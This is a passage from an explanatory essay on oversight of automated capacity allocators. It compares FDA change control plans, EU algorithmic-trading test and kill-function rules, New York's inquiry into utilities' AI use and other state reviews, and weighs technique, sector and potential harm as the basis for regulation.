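The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approaches planned changes in a similar way but reviews them before the product is on sale. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the manufacturer of a medical device to submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application. In guidance it finalised in December 2024 for devices that use AI, the FDA asks for three things:

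- a description of each planned modification;
- a protocol for making it, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release procedure;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the modifications affect one another.

The plan may cover both changes the software makes automatically and changes engineers release, but the device must keep its intended use. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test.

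For the web service, such a plan might allow the allocator to re-estimate σ every night from the last 60 days. The allocator would keep the old value if the new one covered less than 88% of recent evenings, and it could never set σ below 15. The risk assessment would have to address how hidden demand affects σ. To write the plan, the engineers must specify in advance what would count as a bad change.

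The FDA's method has limitations outside medicine. A company can test a new version of image-reading software on stored scans because the software doesn't change which patients have tumours. But an allocator can affect the demand it will later forecast, and stored data won't show that effect. The method also takes time and expert staff for every product, which might be reasonable for ambulance dispatch but would be excessive for a shop's website.

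### Testing and shut-off duties in trading

Automated trading resembles cloud allocation. Its programs act within milliseconds, respond to one another and change often. The EU's trading rules, in force since January 2018, require a firm to test its algorithms, limit the damage they can do and be able to stop them, but a regulator doesn't have to approve each strategy.

A firm must test a trading algorithm in an environment separate from the live market before using it or making a substantial update. Someone designated by senior management must authorise the release. Before the release, the firm must set limits, for example on the number and value of orders, which makes it similar to a canary release. Once a year, the firm must review its systems and stress-test them with twice the highest volume of messages it handled in the past six months.

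During trading, automatic controls block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. Staff, including people independent of the traders, monitor trading as it happens, and alerts must reach them within five seconds. The firm also needs a *kill function* that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders.

| | EU AI Act, Annex III allocation uses | FDA change plan | EU trading rules |
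|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks before use | The provider | The FDA | The firm |
| Changes that need no new approval | Those the provider documented in advance | Those in the authorised plan | Minor updates; a designated person signs off substantial ones |
| Main protection in operation | Logs, oversight and monitoring | The tests in the plan | Order limits, alerts and a kill function |

Trading rules are the best model for overseeing something as fast as an allocator, because they use automatic limits for what happens in milliseconds and people for what develops more slowly. The kill function, which cancels a firm's orders, is harder to apply to allocators. A firm that cancels its orders keeps its current holdings and can usually wait, but stopping an allocator can leave a service short of capacity. A rule requiring allocators to have a shut-off would therefore have to require a fallback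 too.

### New York's inquiry into its utilities

Utilities already use AI to forecast demand and manage capacity, but regulators often don't know where. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electricity, gas and water utilities to report where they use it. The order opens an inquiry that has no findings yet, though Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The utilities have 60 days to reply, so the first reports are due in mid-November.

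Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* quotes the main terms of the order. Each utility must file "a complete inventory" of its uses of AI and disclose the policies and procedures that govern them. The commission will compare these with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Read literally, this definition may include some autoscalers that the EU would exclude.

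The commission is concerned about risks including misconfiguration, bias, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", which presumably means failure in unfamiliar conditions. It also cited existing applications, such as predicting outages and electricity use. In one of its examples, which is close to resource allocation, National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to free up grid capacity for large new customers. If such a system overstates the spare capacity, other customers could bear part of the risk.

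The utilities have replied only in general terms. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections and finding equipment faults early. A National Grid spokesman told WXXI News that the company would provide the inventory and had controls to protect customer data (*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). In these replies, neither company said who can stop an automated system or how it tests changes to one.

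After the first filing, the utilities must report every six months, and the commission will use the reports to consider what rules it needs. For systems that change every night, the reports can show which systems exist and who is responsible for them, but not what they did on a particular evening. Their accuracy also depends on the utilities' honesty and knowledge. WXXI News' *Utility rate probe status unclear after N.Y. comptroller responds to lawmaker* (2026) quotes the state comptroller on a 2020 audit, which found that the same commission "was not verifying utility data", some of it inaccurate. The commission may have improved since then, but it would have to inspect some systems itself to make the inventories convincing.

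New York has also had audits of AI in government agencies, and these did reach findings. GovTech reports that the comptroller examined four state agencies, including the transport and motor vehicle departments, and found central guidance and oversight of AI inadequate. The comptroller also criticised New York City's approach in 2023. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (City & State, 2026) reports on a follow-up, which found that the city had only partly carried out the recommendations three years later. The comptroller could reconstruct what was wrong but lacked the power to change it, which is the third part of accountability.

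Other states are examining the question with different emphases. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) announced an inquiry in March that gives more weight to the benefits of AI for utilities and their customers. In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state regulator to review each AI system and its level of human oversight, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). The request about human oversight is the more useful one for accountability, especially if the answers include how often anybody has intervened.

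### Technique, sector or size of harm

Regulators disagree about what should bring a system under oversight. New York's inquiry uses technique as its criterion, since it applies to AI, while the FDA and the trading rules use sector. The EU AI Act is based in principle on the size of the possible harm, but in practice lawmakers combined all three criteria. A system must be AI and have a listed use, and it may still be exempt if it poses no significant risk. For cars, aircraft and railways, the Act leaves most of the detail to each sector's laws.

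Ordinary inspection works less well on any system that changes itself, whether it allocates servers or ambulances, and this is the best argument for basing oversight on the technique a system uses. But the technique is a poor guide to danger. Ordinary automation caused the AWS outage of October 2025 and Google's of December 2020. A hand-written rule that picks the nearest ambulance by straight-line distance may choose one on the wrong side of a river, and the patient waits as long as if a neural network had made the same mistake. The duties for high-risk AI wouldn't apply to that rule, because it isn't AI.

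Sector regulators know what a failure looks like and already have inspectors and penalties. An electricity regulator can judge whether a reserve margin is reasonable, while a general AI authority would have to learn how. But cloud computing serves every sector. If a hospital, a bank and a power company rent machines in the same region, three regulators may each examine one customer while none examines the allocator that all three depend on.

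Basing oversight on possible harm seems the fairest principle, since it exempts a small web shop and covers a hand-written dispatch rule. But somebody has to estimate the harm before it happens and compare very different kinds, such as an hour without email for ten million people and a six-minute delay for one patient. The estimate can also go out of date without any change to the software. If an ambulance service moves its call system onto an ordinary cloud platform, the platform's autoscaler can then affect whether emergency calls get through, and the engineers who run it may not know. Classification under the AI Act, however, depends on the purpose the provider intended.
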